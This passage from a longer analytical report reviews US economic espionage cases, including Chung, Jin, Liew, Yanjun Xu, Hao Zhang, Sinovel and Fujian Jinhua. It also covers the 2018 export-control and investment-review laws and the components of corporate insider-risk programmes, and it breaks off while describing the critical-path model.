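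Chung told agents that he planned to write a book. His lawyer called him a "pack rat", showed the judge photographs of a house with papers piled even in the bathtub, and said there was no evidence that Chung had transferred anything to China, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009). Judge Cormac Carney, who heard the case without a jury, convicted him in July 2009. "He was a spy for the PRC," Carney wrote in his decision, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese-born engineer convicted of espionage*. It was the first economic espionage conviction at trial. Chung received 188 months in prison, nearly 16 years.

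The appeals court upheld the convictions in 2011. It reasoned that Chung had intended to benefit China in the 1980s, because he had answered Chinese requests. He was still collecting and organising similar material in 2003, and only his own testimony supported the story about the book. A judge could therefore infer that he still had that intent and that it covered the six charged documents. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he had sent any of the six, because the law punishes possession with the required intent.

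Graber rejected some of the inferences drawn from the old letters. Gu said he had retired in 1992. Chung wrote to him in 2003, but the contents of that letter were unknown, so Graber concluded that it could not prove they were still conspiring. She also rejected Carney's finding that Chung had conspired with seven other people during the charged period. The evidence about three of them consisted of journal entries recording social contact, usually over dinner. She upheld only the conspiracy with Mak.

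Such evidence is easy to misjudge, as one letter shows. In 1979 Chung sent course materials to a professor in Harbin and wrote that he wished to contribute to the "Four Modernizations", the Chinese government's development programme. The professor, who had since become a US citizen, later told Chung's lawyers that Chinese intellectuals around the world used that phrase and that it did not imply support for the government. Prosecutors had not told the defence that the FBI had interviewed him. The appeals court held that this failure to disclose made no difference because there was so much other evidence. That seems right, since the exchanges of 1985 and 1987 and the later downloads make a strong case without the letter.

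### Hanjuan Jin

Jin, who was born in China, joined Motorola near Chicago as a software engineer in 1998. She became a US citizen on 20 February 2007, according to the Department of Justice's *Suburban Chicago Woman Sentenced to Four Years in Prison* (2012). She was a foreign national for nearly all her time at Motorola but had been a citizen for a few days when she took the documents at issue.

She worked on iDEN, Motorola's system for mobile phones that also worked as walkie-talkies. In February 2006 she went on medical leave with meningitis and was seriously ill for months. During that leave she sought a job with Sun Kaisens, a Beijing company that developed telecommunications equipment for the Chinese military. One of its managers gave her documents about military projects and asked how much she could help.

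According to Judge Ruben Castillo's account in *United States v. Hanjuan Jin*, Jin then flew back to the United States, reserved a one-way ticket to China and told Motorola that she was well enough to work. On her first day back, 26 February, her manager gave her no specific assignment. She copied thousands of files, returned in the evening for more and left after midnight with two large shopping bags. The next day she emailed her manager to volunteer for redundancy, then went back that night to copy more files.

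Motorola did not stop her, but a customs officer making random checks at O'Hare airport on 28 February asked how much cash she was carrying. She first said $10,000, then $11,000. The officer found $31,252, and a search of her bags turned up Chinese military documents and Motorola papers marked confidential.

Prosecutors charged Jin with both theft and economic espionage for each of three Motorola documents. Castillo heard the case without a jury and convicted her of theft in February 2012. He found no evidence that Sun Kaisens had asked for the documents or that Jin planned to hand them over. But she had admitted wanting to refresh her memory for her next job, and using a former employer's secrets to prepare for a new job counts as an economic benefit.

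#### Why the espionage charges failed

The prosecution argued that Sun Kaisens worked for the Chinese military, that Jin knew it, and that the stolen secrets concerned telecommunications. Castillo accepted all three points but not the conclusion that Jin intended her theft to benefit China or knew that it would.

The military documents in Jin's luggage helped the prosecution by showing that she knew about the company's military work, but they also hurt its case by showing that the Chinese military wanted systems more advanced than iDEN and incompatible with it. The government's best link was three brief references, in two documents, to channel widths that iDEN could in theory use, but a superior, publicly available standard could use them too. Castillo wrote that there was "plenty of speculative proof" that China might have benefited, which was not enough for a conviction.

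Nobody had asked Jin for the documents, and there was no evidence of a plan to deliver them, so the value of iDEN to the Chinese military was one of the few things from which a judge could infer her intent. It was not conclusive, because a person can intend to help a government with something that turns out to be useless.

Castillo sentenced Jin to four years in prison and fined her $20,000. He had acquitted her of the charge that she intended to benefit a foreign government, but at sentencing a judge needs to find only that a fact is more likely than not. By that standard, he found that she "was willing to betray her naturalized country", and he therefore increased her recommended sentencing range under a provision for thefts committed with that intent.

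Writing for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Jin* (2013), Judge Richard Posner upheld Jin's theft convictions and her sentence. Her acquittal on espionage was not under appeal. The recommended range was 78 to 97 months, and Castillo, the sentencing judge, had gone well below it because of Jin's illness and separation from her family.

Jin had argued that stealing a nearly obsolete technology could not hurt Motorola. Posner replied that iDEN still had about 20 million customers in 22 countries, and that Motorola would have had to warn those customers that others might be able to listen in. He accepted that the documents might have been study aids, but said Jin would have arrived in China as a "walking repository of knowledge about iDEN", with a career interest in sharing it.

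### Walter Liew and DuPont's white pigment

Liew's case had much stronger evidence of a government's interest. Titanium dioxide is used in paint and in the filling of Oreo cookies. DuPont made it by a chloride process that was cheaper and cleaner than the older sulphate method, and its newer plants could use low-grade ore. In the early 1990s the Chinese government tried to buy the technology, but DuPont wanted $75 million for a licence, and China chose a Soviet process instead.

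In *United States v. Liew*, Judge John Owens (2017) recounted how Liew became involved. Chinese officials thanked him at a 1991 banquet for being a "patriotic overseas Chinese" who had supplied key technologies. A senior official gave him "directives" about what else he could contribute, and he later received a list of key tasks that included making titanium dioxide by the chloride process.

Liew was an electrical engineer and needed people who knew the process. He got most of the know-how from two Americans, Robert Maegerle and Tim Spitler, retired DuPont engineers whom he met in 1997. Each had certified that he had returned all confidential material. Liew hired both as consultants and paid Maegerle $370,000 between 2004 and 2011.

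Liew had both the drawings and people who could explain them. In his notes of conversations with Spitler, he wrote that a plant would fail without experienced start-up and maintenance staff, "[e]ven with the best technology with stolen prints". Bucy's task force had made much the same point in 1976.

In 2004 Liew told the chairman of the state-owned Pangang group that his company had mastered DuPont's complete method. Pangang companies signed contracts with Liew's businesses for $6.18 million in 2005 and $17.8 million in 2009. Two consultancies that Pangang hired to review the larger project concluded that the technology came from DuPont and recommended consulting lawyers, but the work continued.

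DuPont learned in 2009 that Liew's company might be using its information. In August 2010 an anonymous letter writer told DuPont that Liew and an employee, John Liu, had sold its technology to China. When a DuPont investigator visited Liu's house in March 2011, Liew was there for dinner and hid in the basement. DuPont sued the next month. FBI agents later found relevant material at the homes of Liew and Maegerle, in the offices of Liew's company and in a safe deposit box.

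In 2014 a jury convicted Liew, his company and Maegerle. It was the first federal jury conviction for economic espionage, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017). Liew received 15 years and Maegerle 30 months. Spitler had killed himself the week he was due to sign a plea agreement.

The espionage convictions were for conspiracy and attempt. The trial judge told the jurors that, on those counts, prosecutors did not have to prove that the information was a trade secret, only that the defendants reasonably believed it was. The jury also convicted Liew of completed crimes, but these were ordinary trade-secret offences.

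#### What survived the appeal

The appeals court upheld all the convictions under the Economic Espionage Act. Liew had argued that DuPont lost its secret when it built a plant in Ohio for another company, which later sold the plant. The court found enough evidence that the stolen documents covered different, more advanced technology, because the Ohio plant used only high-grade ore.

The court reversed two other convictions. One was for obstructing justice, because Liew had denied in DuPont's civil suit that he had ever misappropriated its information. The judges considered this too close to an ordinary denial of liability to count as obstruction. The other was for witness tampering, because Liew had told Liu that naming the retired engineers would not be good for Liu's family. The court thought this little different from a lawyer's advice to keep quiet.

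Having overturned those convictions, the court vacated Liew's 15-year sentence and ordered a new sentencing. It also told the trial judge to review the FBI's rough notes of interviews with Spitler, which prosecutors had not given to the defence. Spitler's lawyer said that his client had denied knowingly joining a conspiracy and had told agents that DuPont shipped him the boxes of documents he later sold to Liew. The court said the notes might cast doubt on the verdict if they recorded these statements, but it did not decide the question.

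### What proved intent to benefit a government

The four cases differed most in whether officials had asked for the technology and who was going to receive it.

| Defendants | Request from officials | Intended recipient | Economic espionage charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Zhong | None alleged | Their own start-up, with promised city and provincial funding | Guilty pleas |
| Chung | Several in the 1980s | The Chinese aviation industry, though there was no proof that he sent the charged documents | Convicted by a judge |
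| Jin | No evidence of one | Herself, for a job at a military supplier | Acquitted by a judge |
| Liew | Directives and a task list in the 1990s | State-owned companies, under contract | Convicted by a jury |

In both cases that ended in conviction at trial, officials had told the defendant what kind of technology they wanted. These requests were strong evidence that the foreign government would value the technology and that the defendant knew it. Jin's prosecutors had to rely on indirect evidence for both points.

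However, economic espionage does not legally require a request from a foreign government. Graber contrasted it with the separate crime of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, which requires a foreign government's direction or control. Ye and Zhong's admitted profit-sharing plan shows how a government can benefit without making a request, though no trial court had to weigh the plan.

Judges gave less weight to a new employer's military customers or a request for public money. But the early rulings left it unclear how much a start-up's promises to help a country's industry should count. Prosecutors relied on such promises against Ye and Zhong, and the Second Circuit later gave similar promises considerable weight in Zheng's case.

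The courts also described the law differently. In Liew's case, Owens repeated a 1998 decision's statement that the economic espionage section applies only when a foreign government has sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity. That statement did not affect the outcome of Liew's appeal, and the Second Circuit rejected the same interpretation in 2024. Ye and Zhong's conduct would probably not have met this test, since nobody alleged that officials knew about the theft.

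The order of events also mattered. Chung had dealt with officials long before the crimes charged, so a court could infer that an existing purpose had continued. In Linwei Ding's case, most of the evidence of such a purpose dated from after the copying, and the judge acquitted him on the same element (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*).

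## Jet engine, radio filter and memory chip cases, 2011–2024

In the trials up to 2014, prosecutors mostly had to infer a foreign government's role from letters, company charters and a defendant's notes. In several later cases the state's role was clearer, because an intelligence officer, a state university or a state-owned factory dealt directly with the people who had the know-how. Prosecutors still failed to convict the factory's owner, which by then had been under US trade restrictions for more than five years.

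### Yanjun Xu and GE Aviation

Yanjun Xu joined the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, in 2003 and became a deputy division director in its Jiangsu branch, where his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024), from 2013 he and his colleagues invited engineers from foreign aerospace companies to give talks in China. Xu paid their travel costs and a fee. Before each visit, specialists from state-owned aviation companies or from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics told him what technology they wanted. The specialists met the visitor during the trip, then assessed how valuable the information was and what to ask for next.

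The Soviet ministries in the Farewell papers had also sent their engineers' requests to intelligence officers. Xu went further and brought the engineers and the source together. Bucy's task force had ranked such contact well above documents as a way of passing on know-how.

Xu generally chose people with connections to China. His targets included employees of Honeywell and Boeing, but also Frederic Hascoet, a project manager at the French engine maker Safran. Xu used the name Qu Hui and posed as a director of a provincial science association.

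In March 2017 a man who said he ran the Nanjing university's international exchange office messaged David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation, on LinkedIn. (Xiaoqing Zheng, the GE turbine engineer convicted in New York, is a different person.) David Zheng specialised in fan blades made of composite, which is lighter than metal. The man suggested he give a talk on composite materials in aircraft engines and offered to pay his travel costs. Zheng was already planning to visit his family in China, so he accepted. He warned the man that he could not share GE's proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation. Before he left, he copied five export-controlled GE training documents to his personal computer without permission.

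In China, his host introduced him to "Qu Hui" and gave him $3,500 after the talk. Xu told him he was welcome to come back and speak again.

The FBI looked into the trip and interviewed David Zheng that November. He agreed to cooperate in return for a promise not to prosecute him, and GE cooperated too. On the FBI's instructions, Zheng told his Chinese contacts that he would like another exchange. Xu's requests then became bolder. He raised a list of "domestic requirements" that Zheng could not have discussed without revealing GE's secrets. He asked for a directory of every file on Zheng's computer, explained step by step how to make one, and warned Zheng not to send sensitive material from his GE email account. After receiving the directory, Xu asked Zheng to download GE files and bring his work computer to Europe, where Zheng had said GE was sending him.

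They agreed to meet in Belgium. Xu suggested a coffee shop, so that Zheng's colleagues would not see them. In April 2018 Belgian police arrested Xu and another officer at the FBI's request. Xu was carrying blank memory cards, an empty hard drive and $7,000 in envelopes. The police also seized four telephones, but someone erased one remotely before investigators could read it. The photographs that agents recovered included pictures of Zheng's family and of a handwritten page of questions about the fan blades, with a diagram. Xu evidently wanted to question Zheng as well as copy his files.

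Belgium extradited Xu, and in November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted him on four counts of conspiracy and attempt. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. He claimed that he had wanted only public information, but the appeals court replied that he would not have needed a false name, a cover story and a hidden meeting place to get it.

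The judge had to estimate how much GE would have lost if Xu had succeeded, because the sentence recommended by the guidelines depends partly on the intended loss. Probation officers started from the cost of developing an engine and estimated between about $65 million and $150 million. The judge instead assumed that a Chinese competitor would take 1 per cent of GE's commercial engine business for one year, which gave about $50 million. The Sixth Circuit approved this estimate as conservative, but the loss was hypothetical, since no Chinese company had built a competing engine with GE's blades.

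Xu was sentenced to 20 years in prison. On appeal, he argued that company employees convicted of stealing trade secrets had received much shorter sentences. The court upheld his sentence in August 2024, answering that those employees were not "international spies" who had repeatedly targeted foreign companies over five years. Three months later, after about six and a half years in custody, Xu returned to China in a prisoner exchange. China released three Americans, and President Biden granted clemency to Xu and to Ji Chaoqun, a former student in Chicago who had worked for Xu's branch. Zacharski, the Polish officer who bought Hughes radar secrets, was also freed in a prisoner exchange, in 1985.

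Cases like this rarely reach court because few intelligence officers travel to a country that will extradite them. The number of prosecutions is therefore a poor measure of how often officers approach engineers.

### Hao Zhang and Tianjin University

Hao Zhang and Wei Pang wanted to start a company, and a state-run university helped them. Neither was working for an intelligence service. In 2006 Zhang finished a doctorate at the University of Southern California and joined Skyworks, a chip company in Massachusetts. Pang joined its competitor Avago. Both companies made acoustic filters, tiny components used in phones and military equipment. In a phone, they pick out the radio signals meant for it and block the rest.

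By October 2006 the two men were planning a business in China to compete with their employers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced For Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, And Conspiracy*. While they worked in the United States, they passed trade secrets to each other and to associates in China. In 2009 both became professors at Tianjin University, which hired them partly because they had promised to set up a laboratory for microscopic mechanical devices. The university knew they were bringing trade secrets, and it advised them on applying for Chinese patents and creating a shell company in the Cayman Islands. That company and a subsidiary of the university then formed a joint venture to manufacture the filters.

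Zhang also obtained US patents in his own name, using information he knew had come from Avago. This made the theft worse in one respect, because a patent office publishes inventions for anyone to read, including people who might never have seen the stolen files.

Federal agents arrested Zhang in May 2015, when he flew to Los Angeles for a conference. Judge Edward Davila tried him without a jury and convicted him in 2020 of economic espionage, trade-secret theft and conspiracy. Davila found that Zhang intended to start a business with the stolen information and knew that the business would benefit arms of the Chinese state, including Tianjin University.

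The finding about what Zhang knew distinguishes his case from that of Lee and Ge, the NetLogic engineers whom a judge in the same court had cleared of espionage in 2010. Lee and Ge had sought government money that would mainly have benefited themselves. Zhang had gone into business with a state university, whose subsidiary was a partner in the venture, so the university stood to gain whenever the company did.

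Davila sentenced Zhang to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay the two companies $476,835. Zhang also gave up the patents based on Avago's technology. His sentence was less than a tenth of Xu's, although Zhang had moved the technology to a manufacturer and the GE charges against Xu were only for an attempt.

### How talent programmes work

Tianjin University hired Zhang and Pang openly, and most of what it offered them was legal. China's talent programmes make similar offers on a much larger scale. Provinces and cities run their own programmes alongside national ones such as Thousand Talents. An expert typically applies with the support of a Chinese university, company or local government that wants to host them. Successful applicants get a salary and research money, and may also get help with housing.

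Some recruits move to China permanently, while others keep their jobs abroad and work in China for part of the year, which creates a conflict if both employers want the same technology. A professor can offer a host her published work, but a company engineer's best work usually belongs to his employer, so a programme that selects people for the technology they can bring gives him a reason to promise something he does not own.

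Many countries pay to attract scientists, and no general federal law barred people in the United States from joining a Chinese talent programme. A recruit could commit a crime by taking trade secrets, exporting controlled technology without a licence or lying about the appointment to a federal agency. Hiding the appointment from a private employer might break an employment contract, but that is usually grounds for dismissal rather than imprisonment.

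Later restrictions were mainly conditions on jobs and grants. In 2019 the Energy Department barred its employees and contractors from taking part in programmes run by certain countries. In 2022 Congress told agencies that fund research to exclude members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from the projects they fund. Neither rule covers an engineer at a private company with no government funding.

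In a trade-secret case, the value of programme membership as evidence depends on the details. If an engineer applied with a plan to make his employer's product, the application may show what he meant to do with the files he copied and who he expected to benefit, but an application to teach a subject he had taught for years shows very little.

### Sinovel and American Superconductor

Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker, recruited an engineer to avoid paying a supplier. It bought equipment and software from American Superconductor (AMSC), whose programs regulated the flow of electricity from turbines to the grid. By March 2011 it had contracts with AMSC worth more than $800 million.

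Two Sinovel employees persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, who led an engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to join Sinovel and bring the software with him. Sinovel paid him to copy it, according to the law firm Orrick. On 7 March he downloaded the source code from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Austria. Karabasevic was a Serbian citizen working in Austria, so no American visa check or deemed-export licence would have covered him.

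Sinovel later used the code to make software that it installed in several turbines in Massachusetts. The American companies that built those turbines helped investigators. A jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel of theft and wire fraud in January 2018. Prosecutors had not charged the company with economic espionage.

The court put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. AMSC also lost almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. The dollar figure is more credible than most estimates in this field because AMSC had signed contracts with known prices and the buyer stopped needing them. But it measures AMSC's loss of its largest customer, and is probably far more than another company would have paid for the code.

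The court fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the legal maximum, and Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of the loss. The payments came seven years after the theft.

### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company, wanted to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. It was building a $6 billion plant in the south-eastern city of Jinjiang, according to Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*. To get the technology, it signed an agreement with United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a large Taiwanese manufacturer that made logic chips to other companies' designs and had no DRAM of its own.

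UMC hired Stephen Chen from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, the largest American memory-chip maker, made him a senior vice president, and had him lead the negotiations with Jinhua. Chen then hired J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang from the same subsidiary, and they brought confidential Micron files with them.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* describes what happened next, which UMC later admitted. After UMC's IT department found Micron material on Ho's computer, Chen approved two laptops that were off the company network so that employees could use the Micron files without the department noticing. Wang used one of the files to adjust UMC's design rules, the specifications a chip's layout must follow. When Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives and a laptop. Chen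 became president of Jinhua that month.

A federal grand jury indicted UMC, Jinhua and the three men in September 2018. It was the first case filed under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that gave priority to such prosecutions, according to the South China Morning Post. In 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and paid a $60 million fine, then the second largest in a criminal trade-secret case. Prosecutors dropped the espionage and conspiracy charges against UMC, which agreed to help them in the case against Jinhua.

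A Taiwanese court had reached its own verdict that June. According to Latham & Watkins, which represented UMC and had an interest in stressing the result, the court found that one trade secret had leaked to UMC, fined the company about $3.5 million and rejected the prosecutor's request for another $700 million for lack of evidence. Even so, the fine was far below the figure President Trump gave the United Nations in 2019, when he said that a Chinese state company had allegedly stolen designs worth up to $8.7 billion.

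#### Why the case against Jinhua failed

Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua in February 2024 after a non-jury trial in San Francisco. She ruled orally, and her one-page written order gives no reasons, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). Air Freight News reported that she concluded mainly that prosecutors had not proved Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data.

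UMC's guilty plea did not settle that question, because prosecutors still had to prove their case against the other defendants. The Justice Department's announcement covers what people did at UMC, including Wang's use of a Micron file, but does not mention the delivery of any Micron file to Jinhua. Chen was the most obvious link between the two companies, but he had approved the laptops while he worked for UMC. None of the three men appeared in the San Francisco court, and the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China.

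Jinhua could have benefited from Micron's technology despite its acquittal, because UMC was developing memory for it with the help of at least one stolen file, whether or not Jinhua's managers knew. A conviction required proof beyond reasonable doubt of what Jinhua itself did and intended, and Chesney did not find it. Micron had already settled its own claims against Jinhua in December 2023, seven months after China barred Micron's chips from critical infrastructure.

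### What the Entity List did before the verdict

The Commerce Department had already stopped most of what Jinhua was trying to do by the time of the acquittal. On 30 October 2018 it put Jinhua on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The indictment became public two days later.

The listing meant that suppliers needed a licence to sell Jinhua anything covered by US export regulations, from chip-making machines to software, and Commerce would refuse applications by default. Jinhua's plant in Jinjiang was within months of full production. American and European suppliers and engineers left, and Jinhua could no longer buy the American equipment it needed. The company later argued that the listing threatened its existence.

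Commerce needed far less evidence than a prosecutor would. A committee of officials from several departments can list an organisation by majority vote if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the organisation poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list even after an acquittal.

In *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018), Bureau of Industry and Security officials wrote that Jinhua posed a significant risk of becoming involved in activities that could harm national security, but they did not accuse it of theft. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) was more specific, stating that Jinhua was about to make large quantities of DRAM with "likely U.S.-origin technology" and that this threatened the survival of American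 companies that supplied memory to the military. Lawder (2018), in *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua*, connected the decision to Micron's allegations and to a fear that cheap Chinese chips would flood the market.

The best argument for putting a company on the list before a verdict is speed. If Commerce had waited for the verdict, Jinhua could have been selling memory chips for five years, and no fine would have undone that. The list is also meant to prevent future harm, so it makes sense for officials to act on a risk they cannot yet prove.

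That defence is weaker in Jinhua's case because Commerce's reason depended on the supposed origin of the factory's technology. Any new factory would have put pressure on Micron's prices, and competition alone is not usually a threat to national security. The claim about the technology's origin was close to the allegation that prosecutors later failed to prove. The listing also helped Micron against a competitor it was suing. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, acknowledged the short-term help to Micron but told Fortune (2018) that the administration was trying to set a precedent for how it treats Chinese state-owned companies.

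The business consequences did not fit the court results. UMC admitted theft, paid $60 million and kept its business, while Jinhua was acquitted more than five years after losing its suppliers. By contrast, the State Department sanctioned Linwei Ding's company in 2026, after a jury had convicted him.

The listing may not have closed the plant permanently. In August 2023 an association of chip companies warned that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, was building a network of secret chip factories that included Jinhua. If so, Commerce delayed Jinhua and ended its plans for an independent memory business, but did not keep its factory out of China's chip industry.

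Outsiders can rarely check the evidence behind a listing. In October 2025 a federal judge ruled that the bureau had not adequately justified withholding its files on Yangtze Memory, another Chinese memory maker on the list, as WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025) reported. The judge did not decide whether the listing itself was justified.

### The laws of 2018 and the strike force of 2023

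The Jinhua listing was an early use of the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump had signed eleven weeks before, on 13 August 2018. The Export Administration Act of 1979, which had turned much of the Bucy report into law, was temporary and lapsed in 2001. Presidents then kept the export regulations in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. The new act gave the regulations a permanent legal basis. It also required the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, five more than the maximum for economic espionage.

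Trump signed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) on the same day, as part of the same defence bill. It expanded the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a Treasury-led group of officials that can recommend blocking a deal. The committee had previously reviewed deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business. It can now also review some smaller investments in companies with critical technology, important infrastructure or sensitive personal data. For example, it may review a foreign fund's purchase of 8 per cent of a chip start-up if the fund gets a board seat or access to unpublished technical information. Before FIRRMA, the committee would normally have had no power over such a deal.

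Congress passed both acts mainly in response to a wave of Chinese investment in American technology companies and the weak legal basis of the export rules. Neither act can be traced to the prosecutions of Xu and Jinhua, because when Trump signed them, Xu's indictment was still secret and the grand jury had not yet indicted Jinhua. Sinovel's conviction and Micron's civil suit were public by then and may have added to worry about China, but that is difficult to show.

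The acts would not have done much about these cases either. It was already illegal to steal the files Xu sought, or to export them without a licence. Zhang's joint venture was in China, and UMC's agreement with Jinhua was between a Taiwanese company and a Chinese one, so neither involved an investment in an American business that the committee could review. An early version of FIRRMA would have let the committee examine some deals in which American companies supplied technology to foreign partners, including joint ventures abroad, but not the UMC deal, because Micron was not a party to it. Large technology companies objected, and Congress left such transfers to export controls.

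The clearest policy change from these cases is the use of the Entity List against a company accused of benefiting from theft. Congress had not designed the existing list for that purpose, but officials used it because Micron's allegations were urgent and a trial would be slow.

In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to keep technologies such as advanced chips and quantum computers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It brings together prosecutors, FBI and Homeland Security agents and Commerce's export investigators in about a dozen cities. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was an important reason for creating it, because American components kept turning up in Russian weapons despite sanctions. The strike force made it easier for investigators to look at the same conduct as both a theft and an export violation, though it created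 no new crimes. It announced its first five cases in May 2023. Two were against former employees accused of taking source code from American companies, and the other three concerned goods for Russia and Iran.

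## Insider-risk programmes since 2011, and how thefts were detected

An insider-risk programme is meant to prevent the loss of files or detect it early, whereas a prosecution usually starts after the files have left the company. The programme combines vetting, limits on access, monitoring and a planned response, and it covers every insider. Some companies had run parts of such a programme for decades (IBM was doing so in 1982), but the formal version grew out of the government's efforts to protect its own secrets.

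### From WikiLeaks to defence contractors

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave hundreds of thousands of classified documents to the website WikiLeaks. Manning had a security clearance and took the documents from networks she had permission to use. President Obama responded on 7 October 2011 with an order on classified networks, *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011). The press named it after the leak, as in *Obama issues 'WikiLeaks Order' to protect classified nets* (Route Fifty, 2011).

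The order required every agency with access to classified networks to put a senior official in charge of safeguarding those networks, run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance every year. It also set up a task force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, with staff from the FBI, which had a year to issue minimum standards. The order barred the new bodies from trying to deter or detect disclosures protected by whistleblower laws. It does not mention foreign nationals, and a rule about them would not have stopped Manning, who is a US citizen.

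The standards came out in November 2012, a few weeks late, after long consultation among agencies, according to *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF)*, a page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They required agencies to monitor what people did on classified networks, train employees to recognise and report warning signs, and give programme staff access to personnel and security records.

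The Defense Department extended the requirement to contractors on 18 May 2016. The law firm Holland & Knight's *DSS Issues NISPOM Revisions Requiring Cleared Contractors to Create Inside Threat Programs* (2016) traces the contractor rule to the 2011 order. DCSA, which enforces the rule, describes it in *Insider Threat* as a response to the Washington Navy Yard shooting of September 2013, in which a contractor's employee with a clearance killed 12 people. Both explanations are probably right, since the programmes cover violence as well as leaks, but neither involves a theft by a foreign national.

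Contractors had until 30 November 2016 to comply, according to The National Law Review's *Insider Threat Programs* (2016), and inspectors began checking the next month. A contractor must appoint a senior official, train its cleared employees, put controls on its classified systems, and be able to gather relevant information from across the company. In December 2020 the Defense Department turned the contractors' manual into a federal regulation (Federal Register, 2020).

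The rule applies only to companies that the government has cleared to handle classified information. It does not require most technology firms, which have no classified contracts, to run an insider-risk programme. Even at cleared contractors, it mainly covers classified material. DuPont's pigment process, American Superconductor's turbine software and the Google documents that Linwei Ding copied were all commercial secrets.

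Companies outside the rule decide for themselves what to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI, has published voluntary recommendations in its *Issue Brief*. It advises members to limit and record employees' access, label sensitive data, watch for unusual behaviour and train staff about insider threats. The Forum drew these practices from its members' publications and from talks with their security staff, so they show what companies consider sensible but not how thoroughly each company follows them.

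### The parts of a programme

A programme starts with vetting. A private employer typically checks a candidate's identity, education, references and criminal record, while the government investigates people who need a clearance. This vetting covers a person's situation at the time of hiring. William Bell, who sold Hughes radar documents, had a clearance and became a spy after he ran short of money and made a new friend. Employers can therefore learn more from later changes in an employee's circumstances, and many ask employees to disclose outside jobs and paid trips. David Zheng, the GE engineer whom Chinese intelligence invited to give a talk, did not tell GE about the invitation. If he had, someone could have warned him before he copied the training documents.

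The next part is "least privilege", the security term for letting an employee open only what her current work requires. Hanjuan Jin had no specific assignment when she returned to Motorola after a year's leave, but she could still copy thousands of files on her first day back. For the most sensitive operations, the Frontier Model Forum recommends requiring two or more administrators to act together. These restrictions slow work down, particularly in research, where people get ideas by reading about other people's projects.

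Logs record who opened, copied or sent a file. They can trigger an alarm while copying is under way, and they let investigators work out later what someone took. But they only cover systems the company controls. Guillermo Gaede, for example, filmed Intel's specifications from a screen at home, and the engineers at UMC used laptops off the company network.

Somebody then has to review the logs for unusual activity, usually with software that compares an employee's behaviour with her past behaviour or her colleagues'. Jin's copying would have stood out on either comparison. But an engineer who changes teams or prepares for a deadline may also download far more than usual. Because thieves are rare, most alerts concern innocent people, so an alert alone justifies asking questions but not accusing anyone of theft.

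Insider-risk programmes bring security and personnel staff together because a security analyst who sees a large download may not know that the employee resigned that morning, and the personnel department may not know about the download. They also include lawyers, who can say what the company may lawfully look at. The lawyers and personnel staff help protect employees, since they are more likely than a security analyst to know of an innocent explanation. For cleared contractors, federal regulation makes one named official responsible for the programme. If that official is not also the facility's security officer, the security officer must be closely involved.

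Exit procedures matter because several people in these cases took files just before or just after they left. The Ellery Systems employee resigned one day before the company's source code went to his friend. A company can review a departing employee's recent copying, end their access promptly and ask them to sign a statement that they have returned everything. The statement is weak protection by itself, since both of the retired DuPont engineers who helped Walter Liew had signed one.

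The Cipher Brief's *An All-of-Society Approach to US Counterintelligence* describes a researcher at a large company who resigned, saying she had to help her family in China. Closer monitoring as she prepared to leave reportedly revealed that she was in regular contact with Chinese government agents and had been slowly removing sensitive information. The article is an opinion piece and names neither the researcher nor the company, so outsiders cannot check the story.

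The last step is to refer a suspected theft to the FBI. Cleared contractors must report events that indicate an insider threat to classified information, under the eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*. Other companies can usually choose between calling the FBI, suing and quietly dismissing the employee. An early call gives agents a chance to preserve evidence or stop someone at the airport, but the company loses control over what happens next, including publicity.

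### The critical path

Many programme staff use the "critical path" model to decide what to look for before anyone copies a file. Shaw and Sellers set it out in 2015 in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, after years of work on people who had spied on, sabotaged or attacked their own organisations. The model treats an insider's act as the end of a process in which risks accumulate.

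CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, from a British research centre, describes the stages:

- Predispositions: what the person brings to the job, such as personality or psychiatric problems, earlier rule-breaking or risky social contacts.
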